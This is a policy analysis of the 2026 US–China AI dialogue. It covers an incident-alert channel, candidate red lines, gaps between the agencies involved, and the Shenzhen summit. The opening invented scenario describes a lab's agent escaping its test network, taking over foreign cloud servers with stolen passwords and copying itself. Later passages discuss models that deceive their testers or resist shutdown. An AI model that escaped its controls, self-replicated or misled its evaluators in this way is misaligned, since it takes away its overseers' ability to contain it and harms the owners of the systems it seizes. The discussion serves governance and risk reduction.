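In an invented case, an American laboratory is testing an agent that is good at finding flaws in software. At midnight the agent escapes its test network, uses stolen passwords to take over servers at a cloud company in Hangzhou, and begins to copy itself onto more of them. Nobody told it to do this. By the time the laboratory notices at six in the morning, Chinese engineers have spent three hours watching what looks like an American cyberattack.

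If the two countries have only an alert system, the laboratory informs the US government, which must decide whether the escape is serious enough to report. So far the agent has used up some computing time and done no other damage. A cautious official could wait, and lose the hours in which an alert would help most. If Washington does send an alert, it tells Beijing that the intrusion was unintended and shares the addresses and passwords the agent is using. Chinese engineers can compare these with their own records and start shutting the agent out. Beijing may still suspect a cover story for spying, but a spy would not normally hand over the passwords. The alert system does not make an escape less likely in the first place.

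If the agreement had only limited self-copying, the laboratory would have had to train the agent not to spread and test this before letting it work on other people's software. The agent might then never have escaped. If it had escaped anyway, the US government would have had no duty to tell China and a good reason to keep quiet. Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to the laboratory days later, and they would have had to decide whether it was an attack or a breach of the agreement that the Americans had tried to hide. A rule about use, such as a ban on attacking civilian networks, would not have applied to the escape.

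With both a list of prohibited uses and a notification mechanism, the laboratory would already have trained and tested the agent to prevent an escape. If the agent escaped anyway, officials in Washington would not need to debate whether the incident counts, because copying onto outside servers is on the list. They could send Beijing a short alert within minutes of the laboratory's call and provide details later. They could also tell Beijing what the laboratory had done to prevent the escape, although Beijing would want some way to check that. Six hours would still have been lost before the laboratory noticed the escape.

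The result is worse if the agent is an open-weight model that criminals are running in a third country. They may have removed the limit, and no laboratory is monitoring the agent, so no developer will call its government. The engineers whose servers the agent attacks would probably notice it first. To cover this case, an alert system would need to require whoever detects the agent to report it, as the 1971 agreement did for unidentified objects detected by missile warning systems.

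## How does the report relate to the US–China AI dialogue?

If the United States and China ever agree on what AI models should not do, they will probably negotiate the agreement in the Super Intelligence Dialogue, the government talks on AI that they announced in September 2026. Bessent, who leads the American side, told Axios a week after the announcement that the two countries could agree on limits. This was one negotiator's opinion of what the talks might achieve, and neither government had publicly put limits on the agenda.

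### AI talks inside the trade talks

*President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House fact sheet on Xi's state visit, says the purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". Researchers usually use "superintelligence" (SI) to mean a future AI far more capable than people, but Trump uses it for AI of any kind, so the dialogue is not limited to the most advanced systems.

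The fact sheet also promised a "next exchange" by November, so there must already have been one. On 24 September, Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson He Yadong said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of trade talks, in New York, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met in Geneva in 2024, so this was the first dialogue only under the new arrangement. The meeting at which Bessent proposed the alert mechanism thus became the dialogue's opening session. It took place four months after Beijing announced the dialogue and two months after the latest start date Bessent had given.

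According to a fuller Chinese report of the same press conference, which the financial news site Wallstreetcn took from the state broadcaster CCTV, Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had spoken as the leads for their sides "under the trade consultation mechanism". The follow-up work would also go through that mechanism. The spokesperson did not mention alerts or limits.

For Beijing, the AI talks are part of the trade talks, while the White House presented them as separate. One advantage of Beijing's approach is that the trade negotiators had already met eight times, whereas the Geneva delegations met once. Another is that Bessent and He deal directly with their presidents. But the approach also means that a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the AI talks.

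### Did the November exchange take place?

The White House said the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Neither named a place, but Bessent had already told CNBC on 21 September that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss the risks of AI and ways to communicate about them, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026).

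Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit of 18–19 November, and Bessent was there. He had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he said afterwards the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Shenzhen meeting was therefore probably the promised exchange, or at least replaced it.

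This is not certain, because neither government appears to have announced a separate session. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described the talks as still to come on 17 November. On 24 November, after the summit, a photo caption on the Chinese news site Caixin still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November, though the caption writer may have copied an old sentence. The first session was also part of a larger meeting, and the commerce ministry told reporters only four days later that it had been the first session. Beijing could likewise later describe the Shenzhen talks as a session of the dialogue.

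### Bessent's agenda of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest account of the agenda on 10 November, at the sixtieth anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the United States had begun the dialogue at Trump's direction, to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises his prepared text, which the Treasury released.

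He also expected the two sides to share best practices on how to test advanced models ahead of release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command" of AI, according to a Reuters report on the speech carried in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The alert channel was the remaining item.

None of this is an agreement on what models should not do. Exchanging best practices does not require either side to change its own, and officials can prevent misunderstanding by sharing information, for instance about whether an intrusion was an accident, without restricting any model.

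But it would be hard to discuss testing for long without also discussing limits. Suppose evaluators test how much a model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus. Somebody then has to decide which score is too high for release. If American and Chinese evaluators compared both their tests and the scores at which they would hold a model back, they would have done much of the work needed to agree on a shared limit. They could also compare only their testing methods.

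Bessent would probably not agree to share the results of model tests, if TASS was right that in October he opposed exchanging information about capabilities. Discussing how to test a model would still be compatible with that position.

Even the methods may be hard to share. The US government's test for hacking ability is classified because, according to Asia Society, its thresholds could reveal how the United States conducts offensive and defensive cyber operations. American officials would therefore be unlikely to share it with He Lifeng's delegation. They could more easily share tests that companies and academic researchers have already published.

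After the summit, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a Caixin commentary, that the dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. That would go further than Bessent's agenda, because the governments would discuss obligations for companies rather than just describe their own practices. It would also be difficult for the US, where pre-release reviews are voluntary.

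Human judgement was the agenda item closest to a limit. On 10 November Bessent expected only an exchange of practices on it, but ten days later he reported an agreement between the presidents, at least for military decisions. So leaders can agree on more than an agenda suggests. The agreement he described applies to armed forces, though, and would not bind developers.

Bessent also said in the speech that the need for "new areas of risk management" would grow as the technology advanced. Such risk management could include limits, though he did not propose any in that remark.

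### Trump, Xi and the word "guardrails"

Bessent sounded more hopeful about limits than Trump. On the morning of 24 September, before receiving Xi, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was "China's position also" and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice, which prosecutes federal crimes (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The Straits Times reported that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. He had sounded more willing to add them in May.

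A few hours after the post, Xi said alongside Trump at the White House that "we" had the capability and responsibility to manage AI for good, and to keep its development "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign of some openness to setting boundaries.

It is a rather weak sign. Xi did not name a boundary, and even people who oppose every new rule on AI want humans to control it. Roytburg points out that the phrase closely resembled what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before. There, Yoshua Bengio, an AI scientist who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, had called for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". By using similar words in Washington, Xi could present China as the responsible power without committing it to anything.

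Trump's claim about China's position was partly right. The Foreign Ministry had recently rejected American companies' calls to slow down, so neither government wanted a pause. But Chinese officials had not asked to leave everything as it was. In May the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the two countries, as major AI powers, should work together on AI development and governance, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. After the September summit, Beijing called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

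Beijing also connects the dialogue to its complaint about US export controls. Two days after Bessent's speech, the state newspaper China Daily responded with an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), which supported dialogue and the prevention of misuse but accused the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Roytburg reported that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. The American side says the talks exclude export controls. But the dialogue covers the "benefits" of AI as well as its risks, and a Chinese negotiator could reasonably argue that a country without good chips gets fewer of the benefits.

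China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner as Bessent and was more conciliatory. According to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), he called for the two countries to make cooperation the main theme and manage their differences carefully. In its account, he mentioned trade, science and technology, and culture as areas for cooperation but made no specific offer on AI.

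Trump's line about the Justice Department matters for the kind of limit Bessent could negotiate. Prosecutors can charge a person who uses AI to attack a hospital or make a weapon, so a list of prohibited uses would fit Trump's view fairly well. But a company has to build in a limit on model behaviour before anybody has committed a crime, which is much closer to the new guardrails Trump said he didn't want. The Russian headlines about prohibited uses therefore described something easier for the White House to accept than what Bessent had said.

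There was also resistance among Trump's advisers. Stan reported that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supported the dialogue but rejected any "globalist scheme of control". That objection might not apply to a limit that two governments negotiate between themselves. But in May, Bessent had wanted to take an arrangement with China to the rest of the world, which Kratsios would presumably like less.

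### Who would do the work?

In July, before the dialogue had begun, Asia Society argued that a leaders' endorsement without agencies behind it produces "a channel, not a process". "Channel" here means any line of contact between the governments, not just the one for incidents. Asia Society does not deny that mistrust is a fundamental problem, but it argues that even when leaders want to cooperate, little will follow unless officials can test models, agree on thresholds and make other parts of the government keep to them.

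Its central idea is that both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to evaluate advanced models have little power over them and most of those with power lack that knowledge.

The US government's largest group of AI evaluators works at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let CAISI test their models, but it cannot stop a release. In April 2026, the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations for a while.

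China has the opposite problem in one respect, because the agency that can hold up a public AI service, the Cyberspace Administration, mainly handles online content and data. Developers need its clearance, which requires a security assessment. Institutes such as Shanghai AI Lab know more about extreme risks but have no comparable authority. Many of them belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that foreigners sometimes take for China's version of CAISI, although it does not test models itself.

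Asia Society sorts the work into five functions and finds each of them in a different place:

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the nuclear security agency for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Lab and other institutes |
| Security authority | National Security Agency, other cyber and intelligence agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security, the military |
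| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Planning commission, industry ministry |
| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign Ministry |
| Access to the leader | Treasury, through Bessent | Several senior officials, including He Lifeng |

Suppose Bessent and He agreed that no model may help a novice make a pathogen. In the United States, CAISI could test for this, but a company could decline the test or release its model despite a bad result. In China, the Cyberspace Administration could refuse clearance, but it would need another institution to run the biology tests and would have to accept that institution's judgement. Each government would have to get two institutions to work together in a way they do not now. Until then, its negotiators could not honestly promise that its companies' models would stay within the limit.

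The dialogue's publicly known staffing supports the argument. The commerce ministry named only He and Bessent as leads. Vice Premier He oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade with the United States. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology policy, and a third, Zhang Guoqing, oversees the industry ministry. Bessent has only his small Treasury staff. Neither man could order a model test from his own officials and expect competent results within a week.

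For the 2024 Geneva talks, by contrast, both governments named the participating ministries and agencies. The September announcements of the new dialogue mention no agency that can test a model, and EconoTimes noted that as of 17 November the public statements still did not say who would staff the alert channel. Asia Society had suggested that the involvement of people such as the Chinese AI safety researcher Zeng Yi would be a sign of how seriously Beijing was taking the talks. The commerce ministry mentioned nobody of that kind, though technical officials may have worked in the background.

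The AI talks lack the checkable commitments and formal bodies of the trade talks. China has promised to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans over two years, and officials can count the shipments. The two governments have set up a Board of Trade and a working group on barriers to farm products to deal with the details. In his November speech, Bessent described those bodies, but for AI he described only exchanges that he expected to happen. Officials can't measure AI models' compliance by counting shipments, so without evaluators, Bessent and He would have no way to tell whether a promise about AI had changed anything.

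The historical evidence for the argument is weaker. Asia Society blames the end of the Geneva channel mainly on its being staffed by generalists. But new administrations often drop their predecessors' projects, and Trump's might have dropped the channel even if skilled engineers had staffed it. One failed dialogue is not enough to show which explanation is right.

The argument hardly applies to one important kind of promise, in which leaders say how their own governments will behave. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons was a promise of this kind, and no one had to evaluate a model first. Asia Society itself called it the only concrete AI understanding between the two countries up to July 2026. What Bessent reported from Shenzhen is similar. Leaders can make such promises on a weak bureaucratic foundation, although getting an army to carry them out still takes work. They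 do need the testers to agree on limits for private companies' models.

### What Bessent's remark was worth

Bessent's October remark carries more weight than a commentator's guess because he had just spent a weekend negotiating with He Lifeng and would take part if the subject came up again. But he had reason to sound optimistic, since he was defending talks that he led, and he could not decide the matter himself. Eight days before the interview, Trump had said that he wanted to leave AI where it was. Chinese officials had accepted a dialogue on risks, but this did not commit them to limits, and the two sides had yet to compare their testing methods.

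The dialogue could still agree on limits later, after the alert channel and the exchange of testing practices. Washington and Beijing started with the alerts, which is nearly the opposite of the order Amodei had recommended to the Security Council on 23 September. According to Roytburg, he wanted governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, then build ways to verify them, and only then set up a global alert system.

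## Which uses of AI might the two governments agree to prohibit?

The reports of Bessent's October remark by Brown and the Russian agencies gave no examples of what he thought AI models should not do, and he proposed no limits in his November speech. The candidates for prohibition therefore have to come from earlier official statements and from experts' proposals, some of which American and Chinese scientists wrote together.

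### The experts' lists

Experts usually call such limits "red lines". The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that two Tsinghua University professors and two Western computer scientists started in 2023, drew up five of them in Beijing in March 2024. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- have the power to make copies or better versions of itself unless people expressly agree to this and help;
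- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the treaties against biological and chemical weapons;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other four lines.

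All five limit model behaviour. The list does not mention nuclear launch decisions, presumably because those depend on what governments do with a model. The scientists showed their list to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a sympathetic account on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. The account does not name the officials, and expressing enthusiasm to distinguished guests did not commit them to adopting the limits.

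The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) is broader. More than 300 prominent people, including OpenAI's chief scientist and several well-known Chinese researchers, signed it to call on governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Its organisers, like the World Economic Forum (2025), divide the possible lines into AI uses and AI behaviours. Their examples of uses include nuclear command, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and mass surveillance. Their examples of behaviours include self-replication and help with weapons of mass destruction. The organisers do not endorse any of these examples, and want scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions.

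The organisers also report that six risks came up "independently" at every workshop they held: help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. But the same campaign convened all the workshops. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) has much the same list, but it comes from The Future Society, which helps to run the campaign. The organisers name Brazil, India, Japan and the UK among the governments that sent people to the workshops, but not the United States or China. The workshops are therefore weak evidence of what Washington and Beijing would sign, though they are good evidence of what people in this field worry about.

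Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and the Brookings Institution in Washington, which have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, are closer to the two governments. The CISS collection by Xiao and colleagues is more cautious than either list of red lines and pays more attention to what the two governments would refuse. In a separate 2026 article, CISS suggested that the official dialogue divide its subjects into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and risks to society as a whole. Brookings published a report the same year on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

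All of this work discusses weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but there is disagreement about whether governments should negotiate prohibitions at all. IDAIS and the Global Call advocate enforceable rules, while MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, want the US–China talks to remain an exchange of technical practices rather than become negotiations like those used in arms control.

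### AI that decides to use nuclear weapons

The two governments already have common wording on nuclear weapons. When Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, they affirmed that it was necessary to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) both contain those exact words. The presidents did not sign anything, so their statement consists of the matching sentences in these separate accounts.

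The nuclear sentence doesn't mention AI, and its meaning is clear only because it appears in a paragraph about AI. In both accounts the presidents also say that they should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. China's main readout, which Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints beside the American one, leaves out the commitment on military AI and puts the nuclear sentence last among the points agreed. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought the placement might reflect Chinese reluctance, since Washington had reportedly been pushing Beijing to agree.

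Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters that day. One noted that China had recently refused to sign a Seoul conference text that ruled out AI in nuclear launches. According to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan would not speculate about why Beijing had changed its position. He called the agreement a basic principle to build on and the first of its kind between the two countries. He did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons, and he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward.

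The Lima statement is therefore a political promise, and Biden, who made it with Xi, left office two months later. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania paper, says governments have found this scenario fairly easy to disavow but have made no formal commitments. If Bessent's account to CNBC, reported by AsiaOne, is right, Trump and Xi have since agreed more broadly to human involvement in all military decisions that use AI.

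A ban of this kind restricts how presidents and their armed forces use AI. Both governments have an interest in it because neither leader wants to give up personal control of the weapons, and each is safer if a faulty program in the other's capital can't start a war. They would also give up almost nothing, because neither was planning to do what the ban forbids.

A ban that changed anything would have to cover AI elsewhere in the nuclear system. Suppose a president receives a warning, generated by AI from satellite data, that missiles will land in twelve minutes. The president still decides how to respond, so the government has kept the Lima promise, but the decision depends mostly on the AI's output. Qi Haotian of Peking University similarly writes in the Tsinghua collection that militaries embed AI at many points where people and machines work together, so the problem is much larger than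 who controls "the button".

The Global Call's organisers describe a ban on delegating "critical command-and-control decisions" to AI as a principle the United States and China have already accepted, but the Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, partly because both sides may see benefits in using it there. He suggests that experts examine each step in deploying and launching nuclear weapons and look for an acceptable red line. He also suggests an easier measure, asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle.

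China has a nuclear worry that none of this addresses. Qi writes that AI may help the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces, which could tempt the weaker side to fire first in a crisis. China, which has the smaller arsenal, would gain more from a limit on AI-assisted reconnaissance than from a promise about launch decisions, but the United States seems very unlikely to agree to such a limit.

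Perry World House thinks the overlap of AI and nuclear weapons may offer better prospects for agreement than other parts of either field. It argues that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would apply to military systems that will still be taking shape for years. This is its response to the common objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. The argument is convincing for nuclear command, where militaries are usually cautious, but less so for limits on commercial models, since a company can release a new one whenever it likes.

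### Help for terrorists and criminals

Bessent has raised this subject most often, from the protocol he announced in May to the Axios interview. These groups already break the law, so a useful rule would require developers to stop their models from giving this help.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says in an interview with a colleague that both countries could be victims of attacks by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, and sees a common national security interest in preventing them (Hass and Chan, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*). In a joint statement in February, the American Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association called for more cooperation to keep non-state actors from misusing modern biology (NTI, 2026). They said that unofficial US–China talks had shown significant agreement about the risks.

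IDAIS took up the same subject in London in 2026. Its declaration, which Tsinghua University published, recommends that states recognise AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat and commit to preventing them. It counts anyone who acts without a government's authorisation, including an individual, as a non-state actor. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises its most urgent warning, that within a year people with minimal technical skill would have some of a state's hacking capabilities. Later in June, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States and four allies warned in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks.

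The two governments would probably find the London text easier to agree on than the Beijing one. The Beijing text's 2024 red line forbids helping "actors" of any kind with weapons of mass destruction. Read literally, it would also keep capable AI out of the two countries' own nuclear weapons laboratories. The London text covers people whom no government has authorised, so both governments could accept it without restricting their laboratories.

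Biological misuse is the easier of the two to agree on, because both countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention and neither can openly claim a need for models that help make such weapons. The Chinese government's official AI safety framework lists biological misuse as a risk, although no Chinese official appears to have publicly endorsed a joint ban. The main difficulty is technical, since vaccine research uses the same knowledge and filters can let dangerous material through when the stated purpose is harmless, as Anthropic found with its own filter.

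Hacking is harder to prohibit, because both governments hack and because defenders need the same skills as attackers. A model that isn't allowed to look for flaws in software can't help a bank fix them. The Global Call's organisers try to avoid this problem by naming particular dangers, such as tools that let novices steal passwords on a massive scale. They would also forbid the release of agents that find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can repair them. But whether an agent fits that description depends partly on how fast the defenders work, so the same agent could be acceptable in one country and forbidden in another where engineers repair flaws more slowly.

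Any ban would also have to deal with open-weight models, and experts disagree about whether the two governments should discuss them. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) argues that these models are the best place to start, because the two countries' interests coincide there and rules would be technically verifiable. It proposes a working group of experts, advised by the leading developers, that could later produce shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude open-source policy from the talks entirely.

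A ban that ignored open-weight models would miss the models that worry Bessent most, but it would make for calmer talks, since most Chinese developers publish their weights and Beijing could see any rule on open-weight models as aimed at them. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster has already warned that safety talks might become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

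### AI that copies itself or escapes control

Rules against AI models escaping human control are the clearest example of limits on model behaviour, because the developer has to prevent something that no user asked for. Neither government would gain from an AI agent that obeys nobody. Bessent has named uncontrolled agents as a danger and Xi wants AI to stay under human control, but neither has endorsed a specific prohibition.

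Whether a ban on self-copying covers the ability or the act would matter a great deal. IDAIS says that no system should be "able to" copy itself without approval, and the Global Call's example would prohibit systems "capable of" doing so. Both would restrict the ability. An agent that can manage a company's servers can copy files between machines, and its own weights are files. A ban on the ability might therefore cover many ordinary, useful agents that have never tried to escape. Banning the act instead, with a duty to test for it, would still allow those agents.

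IDAIS puts self-improvement and self-copying in the same sentence, but they affect governments' interests very differently. Hardly anyone makes money from a model that copies itself without permission, whereas one that helps build its successor could be worth a great deal. IDAIS would require human "assistance" as well as approval, so a company that let its agents do nearly all the work on the next model might break the rule even if a manager approved every step. Bessent has said that the United States must not lose its lead, so he could accept a rule against unauthorised copying much more easily than one that slowed American research.

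The Global Call's organisers also mention a "termination principle", a ban on developing systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them. Nobody can shut down every copy of an open-weight model after its release, so the principle, taken literally, would end the publication of the most capable models' weights. This would restrict China's developers most. The Chinese company Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its own models, signed the call, but signatories do not necessarily support every example the organisers give.

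In *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in the China Focus blog's annual essay contest, American student Charlie Andrade adapts the Beijing list into a proposal the two governments might negotiate. He keeps the red lines on self-improvement, weapons of mass destruction and autonomous cyberattacks. Developers would test each advanced model against them before release, and the US government's CAISI and its nominal Chinese counterpart would define words such as "help" and "autonomous". Andrade thinks this is possible now because only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work on the most advanced models.

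He leaves out power-seeking and deception without explaining why. An official would struggle to write a test for whether a model has "unduly" increased its influence, so omitting power-seeking makes sense. Dropping deception is riskier, because a model that can fool its testers could pass the tests for everything else. Given the limits Asia Society describes, both bodies could write definitions but not enforce them.

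### Attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks

A ban on AI attacks against critical infrastructure could apply to governments or to developers. The two governments could promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, which would bind their armed forces and intelligence services. Or they could require developers to build models that won't carry out such attacks. The IDAIS red line on cyberattacks takes this second approach for attacks that a model carries out autonomously.

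A promise between the two governments not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure would start with little trust. At the same Lima meeting that produced the nuclear statement, Biden complained of continuing Chinese cyberattacks on civilian critical infrastructure in the United States. Xi replied that there was no evidence for this, and that China was itself a victim and opposed all forms of cyberattack. Xi could therefore sign such a ban without contradicting his stated position. American officials, who believe the attacks are happening, would have little reason to feel safer, and a secret breach would be hard to prove. Both armed forces may also want to keep the option of cutting off an enemy's electricity in a war.

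The two governments' common interest is defence against third parties. Bessent has worried about attacks on payment systems since early 2026. Fred Teng, who heads the America China Public Affairs Institute, wants them to share information about threats to hospitals and power grids and set up emergency channels. These measures would supplement the alert system but would not prohibit any use of AI. Even this cooperation may be difficult. According to China-US Focus, shared worries about critical infrastructure have rarely led to practical cooperation, because each government first asks whether a proposal gives the other an advantage.

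### Where the interests clash

No major expert list of prohibited uses includes cyber espionage. The IDAIS red line on cyberattacks applies only to those that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm, and a spy who copies files may cause neither. Both governments spy on each other and have reason to want AI that does it well. Even if Bessent and He Lifeng wanted a ban, each would have to ask his country's intelligence services to give up a new tool while suspecting that the other side had kept it.

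The two governments describe battlefield autonomy in similar terms, but their actions are likely to differ more. A Pentagon directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and subjects some autonomous weapons to senior review. China calls for military AI to remain safe, reliable and under human control. Neither position rules out a weapon that chooses its own targets after a commander has approved the mission. The Global Call's example would require "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter but also needs a definition.

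Qi describes the competition for military AI as "a classic zero-sum dynamic", in which neither side is likely to make unilateral concessions. Commanders on both sides know that a drone that waits for permission may lose to one that doesn't. The two governments could still agree on general principles, and Sun recommends keeping to those for now instead of rushing into detailed military talks.

The Communist Party's control of information is a different problem because the two governments disagree about what the harm is. Brown reported the spy chief's warning about "cognitive" warfare, which suggests that Beijing might want to prohibit AI that undermines political stability. That could include a chatbot that tells Chinese users about the Party's past mistakes. Xi also uses the term "red lines" for matters other than AI. In Lima he gave Biden four: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's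 path and system, and its right to development. He called these the most important "guardrails" of the relationship. If an American negotiator proposes red lines for AI, the Chinese side may want to begin with China's political system.

Many in the West want to ban AI surveillance, but Chinese police rely on it. The Global Call's organisers point out that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, adopted a 2021 recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. China was one of them, but according to Anthropic, the customer requests that Chinese developers relayed to Claude included police surveillance work in China. This suggests that a government can endorse a prohibition in general terms without changing what its police do.

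Limited cooperation on false information may be possible. Dong Ting, another CISS fellow, writes that disinformation has barely entered the US–China talks and that the two sides usually raise it only to accuse each other. She proposes that during a crisis they take a few hours to check a suspicious video before responding politically, and that labels showing where an image came from remain readable in both countries. Neither idea requires the governments to agree on which speech to forbid.

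### "A tall order"

Lia Zhu (2026) contrasted two experts' views in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*, an article for the state newspaper China Daily. Zhiqun Zhu, a political scientist at Bucknell University in Pennsylvania, said that international protocols on AI were urgently needed and that the two countries should lead in writing them. But he thought that agreeing on where and how AI can be used, particularly in security matters, would be "a tall order". Chan, the other expert, argues that the two countries can reduce shared risks without broad trust, strategic alignment or compromising their national interests.

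Their views conflict less than the article suggests. Zhu was talking about limits on where and how AI may be used, which were the subject of the Russian headlines. Chan was mainly talking about attacks by non-state actors, and his first recommendation is a set of non-binding guidelines. Chan could be right that the two governments can work together against terrorists even if Zhu is right that the armed forces will not give up much.

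Chan's claim that no national interest need suffer is too strong once guidelines become prohibitions. A rule on dangerous biology might do little harm to either side's interests, but a rule covering open-weight models would affect China's main way of distributing its AI, and a rule on self-improvement could slow American research. *AI Safety*, a 2026 commentary by Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, predicted little agreement from the September summit. The summit produced a dialogue and a plan for an alert channel but no prohibitions, so the prediction was right on this point.

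The most likely new prohibition looks to be on using AI to help non-state actors make biological weapons. It would protect both countries without prohibiting anything either admits to wanting. A ban on AI models copying themselves without authorisation looks the next most likely, provided it does not also cover self-improvement.

| Candidate | What is limited | Who is bound | Official support | Main obstacle |
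|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI deciding to use nuclear weapons | Use | Presidents, armed forces | Biden and Xi, 2024 | Says nothing about AI in warning and command systems |
| Helping non-state actors make biological weapons | Model behaviour | Developers | Bessent; China's safety framework names the risk | Legitimate research needs the same knowledge; open-weight models |
| Helping non-state actors with cyberattacks | Model behaviour | Developers | Bessent | Defenders need the same skill; open-weight models |
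| Copying itself or escaping control | Model behaviour | Developers | Bessent and Xi, in general terms | Separating the act from the ability; self-improvement is valuable |
| Attacking critical infrastructure | Either | Armed forces and intelligence services, or developers | Xi opposes all cyberattacks in general terms | Mutual accusations; military plans |
| Cyber espionage | Use | Intelligence services | None | Both governments want the tool |
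| Battlefield autonomy | Use | Armed forces | Both support human control in general terms | Fear of fighting at a disadvantage |
| Undermining the Party's control of information | Either | Developers, media, governments | Chinese warnings only | The US could not agree to ban political speech |

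## What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen in November 2026?

On 20 November 2026, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese account of their meeting does not mention this, and neither government appears to have published a text. Seven weeks earlier, Bessent had told Axios that the United States and China could agree on what AI models should not do.

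### Two accounts of the meeting

The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a brief hug and much mutual praise. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In his opening remarks, Trump talked about oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, Iran's nuclear ambitions, the trade balance and American farmers.

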